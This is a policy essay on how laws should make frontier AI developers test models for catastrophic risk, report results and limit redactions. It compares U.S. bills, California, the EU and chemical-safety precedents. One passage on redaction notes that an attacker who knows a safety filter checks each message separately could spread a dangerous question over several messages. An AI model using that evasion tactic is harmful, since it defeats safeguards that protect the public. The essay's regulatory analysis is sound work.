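If companies must report the dangerous results they know about, they have a financial reason not to test for them. Suppose a biology test costs $2 million, the company thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a dangerous result, and reporting such a result would cost it $50 million in delays and extra safeguards. Counting only these costs, the expected cost of the test is 2 + 0.2 × 50 = $12 million. Without the duty to report, a company willing to keep quiet could run the same test for $2 million.

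These figures are invented, and companies have other reasons to test, including their own safety, their customers' questions and the risk of being sued. Few frontier developers are likely to stop testing for biological risk altogether. The greater danger is that they will avoid the most revealing tests or run them on too small a scale. If a model raises beginners' success rate from 10% to 30%, a trial with 30 people in each group has at best an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. A trial with 150 in each group would nearly always produce one. A company that preferred not to know could run the smaller trial and truthfully report "no significant uplift".

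The obvious remedy is to require the tests themselves. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most compute-intensive models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. California requires tests indirectly, by making large developers follow their own published frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to test for biological risk, it breaks the law by skipping the test.

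The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the indirect route by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The department could presumably specify which risks developers must test for and how thoroughly. Without strong minimums, a developer could choose a threshold so high that its model never crossed it. It could also raise the threshold when a bad result seemed likely, although it would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

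The American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would go further by having the government test models. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to examine each model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

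For a release on 1 June, the company would have to hand over its model by about 2 May, or by 2 April to leave room for the extension. The agency might therefore not start its own tests until one or two months after the company's tests had revealed cause for concern. It might never receive a model that the company kept for internal use. According to MeriTalk, the company could also deploy the model if the government did not finish its review on time. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but the safeguard then depends on the agency having enough testers.

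Requiring tests cannot fully solve the incentive problem, because a company can comply with a half-hearted test. If reports gave only a conclusion, an ordinary reader would see little difference between a careful test and a careless one. The contents of the report therefore matter as much as the duty to test.

### What a usable report contains

The most developed proposal for what a report should contain covers chemical and biological evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard meant to let outsiders judge how much weight a result deserves. It was written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and the paper adds preliminary guidance for trials with human volunteers.

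Suppose the company's threshold rests on a benchmark of 100 questions about why laboratory procedures fail, and its model answers 62 correctly. A report giving only that score would be almost useless. Under STREAM, the company would explain which threat the questions relate to and which score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It would also include a sample question and answer, and describe how experts or another model graded the answers and how often graders agreed.

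The reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. The score of 62 could come from a model with its safeguards off, given good instructions and several attempts at each question. A version that refuses dangerous questions might score 15. If the developer published only the 15, the model would look far safer than it would be once someone found a way around the refusals. STREAM therefore requires reports to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods.

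A score also needs a comparison and a margin of error. If a model scores 62 on 100 questions and specialists average 50, the model may be only slightly better than the specialists, because the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way. If the "specialists" were undergraduates working for half an hour, the scores don't show how the model compares with experts. The standard calls for a description of who the human participants were, how testers recruited them and how their test differed from the model's.

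The last part of STREAM covers interpretation. The developer should say what it concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind and whether it wrote that down before the test. It should also disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before deployment and whether they had any notable disagreements. These last two items would be particularly useful to an official, because they would help distinguish a developer that debated its result for three months from one that got the same result two days before launch.

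Current reporting is patchy. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of a published benchmark with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can follow such changes only if developers document them well. McCaslin and colleagues also note that a controlled trial of bioweapons planning in Anthropic's report on Claude 4 has limited value if outsiders cannot examine its method.

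The American bills would require much less. The FRONTIER Act would require "the results" of each catastrophic-risk assessment and the extent of third-party involvement, but it doesn't mention the model version, elicitation or a human baseline. It would let the Commerce Department regulate the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, which might be enough to adopt something like STREAM. The AI Incident Reporting Act lists the date of discovery, any suspected attacker or safeguard failure, and the implications for security. These items suit a break-in but would help an official little in understanding a benchmark score, though the Secretary could add to the list.

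STREAM has limits that a regulator would need to allow for. It measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item while describing a poor test. Some details could also help an attacker, and STREAM suggests that developers give those to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The requirement to state a "rule in" score beforehand would still help define what triggers a report, as well as what it contains. A law could start the seven days when a model reached that score, which would leave much less room to dispute what the developer believed.

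### "Substantial risk" in the Toxic Substances Control Act

Chemical companies have worked under a vague result-based trigger since 1977. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies that make, process or distribute a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The AI Incident Reporting Act's "reasonably believes" standard requires companies to make a similar judgement.

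Congress did not define "substantial risk". EPA guidance in 1978 described it as a risk of considerable concern, based on how serious the effect was and how likely it was to occur. The guidance gave companies 15 working days to report and told them to give little weight to exposure when a study showed a very serious effect, such as cancer or birth defects. Many companies nonetheless reasoned that a bad result in rats mattered little if workers and customers encountered only small amounts of the chemical. They did not report the studies, and the EPA had no way of knowing that they existed.

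In 1991 the agency offered a limited amnesty called the Compliance Audit Program. Companies that signed up would search their files for studies they should have reported and pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each one on effects in humans and $6,000 for most others. No company would pay more than $1 million in total. The ordinary maximum penalty was then $25,000 for each day of violation, so withholding a single study for a year could in theory have cost a company over $9 million.

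At $6,000 per study, a company reached the $1 million cap after 167 studies. Further studies added nothing to the penalty, so once it had decided to take part, a company with many unreported studies had good reason to submit the doubtful ones too. More than 100 companies joined, and they submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some of these were probably defensive filings about minor risks, a problem that heavy fines can make worse. Still, a few dishonest managers are unlikely to account for a backlog that size. Much of the industry had read the trigger more narrowly than the agency did.

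The programme also exposed problems in the EPA's guidance. Companies objected that they could not tell when they had to report contamination of air, water or soil, and the EPA suspended that part of the guidance to rewrite it. It published the final version twelve years later, in 2003.

The 1991 amnesty did not bring in some of the most important evidence. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981, after learning from its supplier 3M about eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats, DuPont tested the blood of female workers and found that PFOA had passed from a mother to her unborn child. Later in the 1980s it found the chemical in tap water near the plant. DuPont did not report the blood result under section 8(e), and the EPA still did not have it when the amnesty ended.

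The agency learned of these findings in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's internal documents while representing a local farmer whose cattle were dying. It brought a case in 2004, more than two decades after the blood test. DuPont argued that it did not have to report the information because the information did not show a substantial risk. The company settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, so that argument was never fully tested. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute.

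An AI developer could use DuPont's defence too. A company with an alarming biology result could say that the volunteers were unusually skilled, that the test omitted the hardest steps, or that its safeguards would stop real attackers. Any of these might be true, but a report is meant to let someone other than the company decide. A trigger that depends on the company's overall conclusion about risk defeats that purpose. A test score fixed beforehand, or the crossing of a published threshold, would be a better trigger because the duty to report would begin before the company had reached its own conclusion.

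The chemicals law also shows how a power to require tests can fail. Section 4 allowed the EPA to order testing, but generally only after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people might be widely exposed to it. The agency often needed data to justify a testing requirement, which it then had to impose through a formal rule. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. Congress made testing orders easier in 2016. A frontier AI law would avoid this problem by requiring a basic set of tests for every covered model, whether or not anyone suspected a danger.

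### CIRCIA and the cost of leaving definitions for later

A reporting duty can also be delayed because the rules defining its trigger are unfinished. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. Once the trigger is defined, it will require organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The 72 hours run from when the organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, much as in the FRONTIER Act.

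Congress left CISA to decide, within broad limits, which organisations the law covered and which incidents were substantial. Organisations would not have to report until the agency's final rule took effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and industry groups objected that its definitions were far too broad. The final rule was due in October 2025, but that September the government moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law was enacted.

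The statute's 72-hour deadline bound no one during the delay, which was partly due to the difficulty of defining a reportable incident. A narrow definition would have missed serious attacks, while a broad one could have overwhelmed a small agency with reports and made companies fill in forms during an emergency. Congress had avoided the choice by leaving it to CISA, where the same disagreements resumed.

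The AI Incident Reporting Act has the same weakness. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which developers and models the law covered, and no developer would have to report until it did. CISA had three and a half years to write its rule and missed the deadline, so 180 days looks optimistic. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to delay because it defines frontier models and critical safety incidents in its own text. But developers would have to send their 72-hour reports through a channel that Commerce has 180 days to build, and they couldn't submit them until it exists.

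Executive Order 14110 dealt with the problem more simply. It required the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report, and set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to apply until the department did so. The AI Incident Reporting Act could likewise cover every model above that threshold until Commerce makes its designations, with a temporary email address for reports.

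## Trade secrets, redactions and public access

A developer that reports on time may still withhold a test result, either from the public alone or from the reviewing body as well. Withholding it only from the public is often reasonable, because an official can still judge the result. If the reviewing body doesn't get it either, nobody outside the company can check the company's conclusion.

### What developers have good reason to withhold

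In the sixty-person trial described earlier, nine of thirty beginners succeeded with the model's help and three of thirty without it. A full report would describe the laboratory tasks, the steps where volunteers got stuck and the questions that drew the most useful answers from the model. Someone planning an attack could use it as a study guide. Details of safeguards can help an attacker just as much. If a developer discloses that its filter checks each message separately, an attacker knows to spread a question over several messages. Publishing benchmark questions can also spoil the benchmark, since later models may learn the answers in training.

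These reports also contain developers' commercial secrets. An account of how testers got the best performance out of a model may show competitors a technique that took months to develop.

These arguments are much weaker for the success rates. The figures might encourage an attacker to try the model, but he would not learn from them how to use it. Customers, researchers and legislators need the figures to judge whether the developer's reassurances are justified. A sensible redaction would therefore remove the laboratory protocol and prompts but leave the group sizes, success rates and model version.

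Some numbers are harder to classify. Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 4 of every 1,000 attempts. An attacker who reads this learns that a thousand independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰). The figure is also the best available measure of how well the safeguards work. The public version might reasonably omit such a figure, provided that a competent official receives it.

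### The FRONTIER Act's general redaction rule

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets developers redact anything they publish under its transparency section, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and annual compliance audits. A developer may redact to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity or "risk-prevention mechanisms", to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

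The published version must describe the kind of information removed and justify its removal. The developer must keep the redacted information for at least five years and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. The bill sets no deadline for sending that copy.

If the developer published its report on the sixty-person trial with the success rates blacked out and a note that it removed them to protect public safety, the Under Secretary would still eventually see the figures. But the transparency section has no procedure for challenging the redaction, and it requires the redaction to serve a permitted purpose, not to be necessary. The Under Secretary may issue standards for justifications but doesn't have to.

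A developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" in a transparency report about any subject the report must cover, and this rule could prevent the worst abuses of redaction. Suppose a developer publishes its model's benchmark score of 15 with safeguards on and blacks out its score of 62 with them off. Every visible statement would be true, but the Attorney General could argue that the report as a whole breaks the rule. The developer could reply that it acted reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under the bill. The rule does not cover frameworks or audits.

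Critics of redaction rules like this one object that the permitted grounds are too broad. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security + Technology makes this objection to a federal blueprint that OpenAI published under the same title in June. The blueprint would allow redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories Khan calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan also notes that the blueprint's annual audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its report was complete or its redactions were justified.

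The FRONTIER Act avoids the vague term "proprietary information", but its term "risk-prevention mechanisms" may be worse, since describing those mechanisms is much of what a safety report is for. "Trade secret" is also broad. Federal law defines it as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which can include knowledge of what failed. A developer could therefore claim that its finding that its safeguards don't work is a trade secret, arguing that a competitor would save money by not trying them.

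Khan's proposed remedies include a fixed list of contents for reports, a confidential unredacted filing, and an adjudicator for contested redactions. The FRONTIER Act would require the confidential filing for all published reports but would provide a form of adjudication only for the largest developers.

### Disputed redactions in assessment reports

Developers in the bill's top tier must also publish the assessment reports written by their independent verification organizations. The redaction rule is stricter for these reports: a developer may redact them "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect the same kinds of interest, or personal privacy. The developer cannot edit the official copy, because the organization sends it directly to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also ask for the full report and the material behind it.

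The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted into the scheme can request a review of any redaction they think is too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction complies with the bill, and can read the original privately if necessary.

For example, a company that receives an assessment report on 1 March has until 31 March to publish its redacted version. If the Attorney General objects on 15 April, the Under Secretary must decide by 15 May. The redacted information could stay hidden for at least 75 days after the company received the report, and even then the bill does not explicitly require the company to restore it. However, the company must publish a version whose redactions comply with the bill, and the Attorney General can seek a fine or an injunction if it violates this requirement. A decision against the company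 would therefore be useful evidence in court, although a deadline for republishing would be simpler.

The public cannot request a review, and it is unclear whether state attorneys general would see the unredacted assessment reports. One clause of the U.S. House text lets them opt in to receive the originals, but another has the developer send them the redacted version. If they received only the redacted version, they would have to decide whether a redaction was too broad without knowing what it covered.

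The review procedure also does not cover the transparency report, which contains the company's evaluation results. Even a top-tier developer could redact the success rates in that report under the looser rule, and no official could start a review.

### Who sees the full compliance audit

The bill is ambiguous about whether officials receive the annual compliance audit unredacted. The audit clause requires the developer to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. If the Under Secretary or the Attorney General asks for the report, the developer must provide it "redacted consistent with subsection (f)". But subsection (f), the general redaction rule, requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

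The better reading is that the general rule and the specific clause about audits both apply. The general rule covers every report published under the section, including the audit, so the Under Secretary would get the full audit as well as the redacted copy that all the officials would get. A developer could argue that the specific clause overrides the general rule, because it would be odd to provide for requests to see a redacted audit if the Under Secretary already had the full one. But the clause on requests would still have a purpose, because it would also apply to the Attorney General.

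Even under this reading, a redaction could hide a violation from the Attorney General, who would bring any federal lawsuit. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped the biological trial its framework required, and the developer blacked out the finding as a description of its risk-prevention mechanisms, the Attorney General would receive a report with that paragraph missing. A court could order the developer to produce the original, which it must keep for as long as it has a frontier model deployed plus five years. But the Attorney General might have to sue before learning that there was a reason to.

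The auditor would be entitled to see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but would have no duty to assess the redactions. Congress could fix both problems by giving the Attorney General the full audit and requiring the auditor to state whether the developer's redactions were justified.

### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue, and a judge can read the document privately and order the agency to release any part that no exemption covers. Journalists and researchers can therefore challenge secrecy over most government records without an official's help.

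The U.S. House of Representatives text would end that option for assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under its verification section. They would be exempt from FOIA in full, including any parts that contained no secret, and the exemption would never expire. A developer that over-redacted the public version would have to worry only about a challenge from the few officials who can request a review. (Since 2009, a new law creating a FOIA exemption has had to cite a particular paragraph of FOIA, and this one doesn't. A requester could try to exploit the omission, but a court would probably follow the bill's obvious meaning.)

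The exemption does not cover filings under the transparency section, such as unredacted transparency reports, incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident reports and quarterly summaries, but it does not expressly exempt them from FOIA. They would probably stay secret anyway, because FOIA already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened that protection in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Until then, courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Now the information qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private, at least when the government has promised confidentiality.

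The argument for a complete exemption is that companies will write more candidly if they know that competitors and litigants cannot get the report. This is a fair reason to withhold test protocols and descriptions of safeguards, but a less convincing reason to withhold a verification organization's overall finding that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, since the organization writes that finding and the developer is supposed to publish a summary of it.

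### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 allows redactions only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years. This test is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's general rule, but California doesn't require developers to send the state an unredacted copy. Officials who doubted that a redaction was necessary would have to investigate to see the missing information, which the developer could destroy after five years.

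California also exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports by company whistleblowers from its public records law. State officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If the office recorded one theft of model weights in a year when newspapers had covered one, readers would know which developer was involved. To prevent that, the office might have to leave out nearly all the useful information.

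The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave officials more access. It let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol with redactions only where federal law required them. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, probably including its approach to redaction.

The European system gives the regulator more information than California's does, and the public less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies following the EU's Code of Practice must supply their frameworks to the European AI Office, whereas California requires publication. The AI Office also gets the full Model Report, except what national-security law requires the company to remove. The company publishes a summary only where the public needs one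 to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

| Document | Limit on what the developer may withhold from the public | Who receives the full version | Special procedure for challenging redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act transparency report | Must serve a permitted purpose | Under Secretary | None |
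| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Must serve a permitted purpose | Probably the Under Secretary, but not the Attorney General | None |
| FRONTIER Act assessment report | Must be reasonably necessary | Under Secretary; Attorney General on request | Review within 30 days, at an official's request |
| California transparency report | Must be necessary | Nobody outside the company | None |
| EU Model Report | Public summary only where needed | European AI Office | None in the Code |

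The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose test results, methods or thresholds for catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "new" would spare a law already in force, such as California's. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's planned revision would spare more protective state laws. A state rule that allowed fewer redactions would presumably count as more protective, though a developer could argue that secrecy about dangerous tests protects the public better.

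### Confidential chemicals, before and after 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could mark information in the notice as confidential without first having to justify the claim. The EPA generally had to treat that information as confidential unless it challenged the claim.

In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of these notices contained information claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year because it lacked the staff time to challenge more. It focused on health and safety studies of chemicals already on the market, so the two figures do not cover the same set of claims. Still, a company filing an unjustified claim had little reason to expect a challenge, and if it lost one, it would normally lose the confidentiality but face no further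 penalty.

Companies withdrew nearly all the claims that the EPA challenged, which suggests that many companies had no serious defence for them. The agency had picked doubtful cases, so the withdrawals don't show that most claims were bad.

The act already denied confidentiality to health and safety studies, but companies often got around this by claiming that the chemical's name was secret. The public might learn that a substance had caused tumours in rats without learning which substance it was. An AI developer could similarly publish an alarming test score but redact the version of the model that produced it. The law also prevented the EPA from sharing confidential information with state officials, even when they wanted it for emergency planning.

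Congress rewrote these rules in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016. Companies must now substantiate most confidentiality claims when they make them, though some categories of information, such as details of manufacturing processes, are exempt. The EPA must review nearly all claims to keep secret the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation, generally within 90 days. If the EPA rejects a claim, it must give the company 30 days' notice before releasing the information, and the company can sue to stop the release. Most protection expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again. The EPA can also share confidential information with state governments, emergency responders and doctors who need it, under conditions that limit further disclosure.

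The reform also led to a 2019 federal appeals court ruling on what a justification should contain. The EPA's questions for companies that wanted to keep a chemical's identity secret did not adequately address whether a competitor could work it out by analysing the product, and the court ruled that this omission was unreasonable. Many trade-secret claims about AI models would be weaker if developers had to answer the same question. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can run its own biology benchmark on it and get a similar score, at least for the version with safeguards. The developer's method for eliciting the model's best performance may still be a secret, but the score hardly is.

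### Section 6(b) and the delay before a warning

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission can tell the public. Before releasing information that would let people identify a product's manufacturer, the commission generally has to notify the company and let it comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. Congress cut the minimum comment period from 30 days to 15 in 2008. If the commission rejects the company's objections, it must usually notify the company again before releasing the information, and the company can sue in the meantime to block the release.

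The rule is stricter for information that companies report. Manufacturers must tell the commission promptly about products that may be seriously dangerous. A 1981 amendment generally bars the commission from publishing those reports unless the company consents or agrees to a remedy, or the commission starts legal proceedings. Congress later also allowed disclosure when the commission publishes a finding that public health and safety requires it.

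These restrictions also apply to freedom-of-information requests. In the 1970s, consumer groups asked the commission for accident reports about television sets, and the manufacturers sued to stop their release. The Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers in 1980, holding in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* that the commission had to follow section 6(b) before it answered such requests.

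The Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, shows how confidentiality can hide a danger from the public. On 5 April 2019 the commission and the company issued a warning that mentioned ten infant deaths since 2015. Three days later, the magazine Consumer Reports linked the product to at least 32 deaths since 2009. It had found some of them in data that the commission had released with the product names left in by mistake. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April. The company and the commission had both known of deaths that parents had not heard about, and the full pattern became public only because of the commission's mistake.

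But regulators also make mistakes, and section 6(b) exists partly to prevent them. In August 1973 the commission banned several spray adhesives because preliminary research had linked them to chromosome damage. Other scientists could not confirm the result, and the commission withdrew the ban early the next year. By then, some pregnant women who had used the sprays had reportedly had abortions. The research was as preliminary as a result of nine out of thirty, and in that case a slower announcement would have been better.

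Frontier developers publish their own transparency reports, so the problem would mostly arise when the Under Secretary learned of a danger from a confidential filing. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of section 6(b), but it doesn't clearly authorise a public warning either. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so a cautious official might keep quiet. The bill would be safer if it allowed disclosure after a written finding of serious danger and gave the developer a day or two to correct errors.

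### Who justifies, who decides and when secrecy ends

Experience with the chemical law suggests that developers should justify each redaction when they file the report. The note in the public version can be brief, because a full explanation may give away the secret. The explanation to the reviewing body should be detailed enough for the body to test. For a trade secret, the developer should state whether competitors could obtain the information by querying the model. If the developer cites public safety, it should explain how an attacker would use the redacted passage. A senior employee should sign the explanation, so that somebody has to consider whether each claim is true.

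An official should then decide, without waiting for another official to complain. The EPA received too many claims to review them all, but there are far fewer frontier AI reports. If ten developers each published four documents a year with 25 redactions apiece, and each redaction took two hours to review, the total would be 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. These numbers are invented, but a government could pay for the work even if the true total were five times as large. Developers should be able to appeal to a court, with a short deadline so that they can't use appeals to hide a result until the next model comes out.

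Stricter redaction rules may also encourage developers to write vaguer documents. For example, a promise that a company "may consider" pausing development contains nothing to redact. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in established industries, and found that discretionary wording limited what regulators could verify. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. Redaction rules therefore need an accompanying list of required contents, so that readers can spot omissions as easily as redactions.

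The FRONTIER Act sets no date on which secrecy ends. It requires developers to retain redacted information for five years but never to publish it. A single expiry date would be crude, because the reasons for secrecy last for different lengths of time. A technique for eliciting a model's best performance may be out of date in two years, so a trade-secret claim could expire then unless the developer renewed it with fresh reasons. Details of a security flaw could become public once the developer had fixed it and withdrawn the affected models. Instructions that would help someone make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, and they should remain secret for as long as a periodic review finds them dangerous. The success rates from the same trial need not be kept secret that long.

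## National-security exemptions

Governments also have secrets about frontier models, partly because their armies and intelligence agencies buy the models. A national-security carve-out is an exemption or delay justified by defence, intelligence or classified information. A law can exclude military uses altogether, exclude the government's own activity from its definition of risk, let developers publish later, or let them file through a channel open only to people with security clearances. Any of these can protect a real secret, but how much oversight remains depends on who can invoke the carve-out, who can review that decision and when the secrecy ends.

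### How the laws treat defence and government use

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply, and so must a military system later used for ordinary policing. The wording fits frontier models badly because it refers to "AI systems", the finished products, while the Model Report concerns the model inside them. A company that made a model only for armies would probably claim the exclusion anyway, citing another clause that leaves national security to the member states.

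The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 also does. This is reasonable because the definition includes a model's help in developing a cyber weapon that could cause more than $1 billion in damage. Without some exclusion, a company working on such a weapon for the Defense Department might have to publish an assessment of what the weapon could destroy.

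But the exclusion is wider than that purpose requires. Suppose a federal laboratory used a model in lawful research on defences against pathogens. An accident there might kill many people, but the developer could leave that risk out of its assessments by arguing that it came from lawful federal activity. The developer might also have to take the laboratory's word that the work was lawful, because the legal opinion could be classified. The same definition determines what goes into the quarterly summaries and the verification organizations' reports, and when the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. A narrower clause would exclude only the harm that an agency lawfully intends, so developers would still have to assess accidents, theft and loss of control.

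The bill also lets a developer delay publishing its transparency report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". The developer may wait until it first deploys the model without those obligations, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment starts. This is a strength of the design because an official has the results from the first day.

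The developer decides whether to defer publication, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse. "Security" alone is enough reason, so a restricted release like that of Anthropic's Mythos could qualify if the companies with access had to keep it confidential. A developer that sold a model only to such customers would never have to publish.

The bill is also poorly drafted on what happens to a deferred transparency report once it arrives. The Under Secretary must review developers' incident reports and risk summaries, and limit access to staff who need to know what they contain, but neither rule covers deferred transparency reports. The Under Secretary could therefore leave a highly sensitive evaluation unread, and would have no specific duty to restrict who saw it.

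None of this gives developers a classified channel. Officials promise to keep confidential reports private, but classified reports can lawfully go only to people with a clearance and a need to see them, on approved computer systems. The bill mentions a classified annex only for the Secretary's notices to Congress about emergency orders. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress on incidents would leave out anything that could compromise national security. Congress could therefore receive a classified account of why the Secretary suspended a model, but not of a serious incident that led to no suspension.

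| Carve-out | Who invokes it | Who can review it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: exclusively military, defence or national-security use | The provider or user, without applying to anyone | A regulator or court that learns of the use | When someone uses the system for another purpose |
| FRONTIER Act: lawful federal activity | The developer, in its own risk assessments | No special procedure; a court could consider it in an enforcement case | Never |
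| FRONTIER Act: confidential deployment | The developer | The Under Secretary receives the report but cannot refuse the delay | At the first deployment without the confidentiality obligations |
| FRONTIER Act: classified annex on an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | Four congressional committees | No date set |

California's incident rules may offer a way around the lack of a classified channel. Under the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares to the office that it will follow the federal rule can then comply with California's without sending the state its incident reports. That would suit a classified incident, but there is not yet a general federal reporting duty for the office to designate.

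### One model, two kinds of customer

Suppose a company makes two versions of the same model. The public version refuses dangerous questions, so it scores 15 on the 100-question biology benchmark described earlier. The other version, made for a defence ministry whose scientists study protection against biological weapons, answers them and scores 62. The company delivers the defence version on 1 March under a national-security secrecy agreement and starts selling the public version on 1 June.

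If the customer is the US Defense Department, the FRONTIER Act requires the company to give the Under Secretary a transparency report by 1 March, which can leave out risks from the department's own lawful work. The company must publish a report on the public version by 1 June, but it is unclear whether it must also publish the earlier report. If the two versions count as one model, the public launch ends the deferral of publication. If they count as different models, the company has never openly deployed the defence version and can keep the earlier report secret indefinitely. The bill treats a new feature or fine-tuning option as a modification of an existing model, which favours publication, but the company would have a reason to argue that the versions are different models.

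Publishing the score of 62 would probably do little harm. A competent test of the public version would include a run with the safeguards off, which would produce a similar score that the company could publish without mentioning the ministry. A transparency report can leave out how the ministry uses the model, which is the information that needs protection.

A European defence ministry would get nearly the opposite treatment. The EU's exclusion would cover the defence version as long as the ministry used it only for defence, so the European AI Office would receive a Model Report only on the public version. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion covers only the US federal government, so an American company would have to assess catastrophic risks from the European ministry's work, although it could still defer publication.

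Suppose intruders copy the defence version's weights from the Defense Department's network on 10 July. The FRONTIER Act counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident regardless of who was using the model, so the company must report the theft within 72 hours of learning of it. But if it learned of the theft in a classified briefing, it could commit a crime by reporting the details through a system not approved for classified information. The bill does not specify which duty comes first. A federal appeals court declined to answer a similar question in a 1990s case about toxic waste.

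### The Air Force base near Groom Lake

In 1994, former workers and a worker's widow sued over hazardous waste at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51. The workers complained of exposure to smoke containing chemicals, according to *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case*, a report from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Ninth Circuit's main appeal ruling, *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), describes in full what followed.

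The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their hazardous-waste sites. It also requires the EPA to inspect those sites and publish its reports. The president may exempt a federal facility from a requirement if he decides this is in the country's "paramount interest". Each exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must report it to Congress with his reasons.

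One of the two lawsuits, against the EPA for failing to inspect the base, quickly produced results. EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, the Air Force submitted an inventory, and Nevada officials with clearances got access to the inspection report. The trial judge then held that the EPA also had to publish the reports, because the act made no exception for classified information. He gave the government time to obtain a presidential exemption, and President Bill Clinton signed one on 29 September 1995.

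Clinton's exemption released the base only from having to disclose classified information to unauthorised people. The rules on inventories and inspections still applied. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter had completely exempted another military site, Fort Allen, from this act and other environmental laws.

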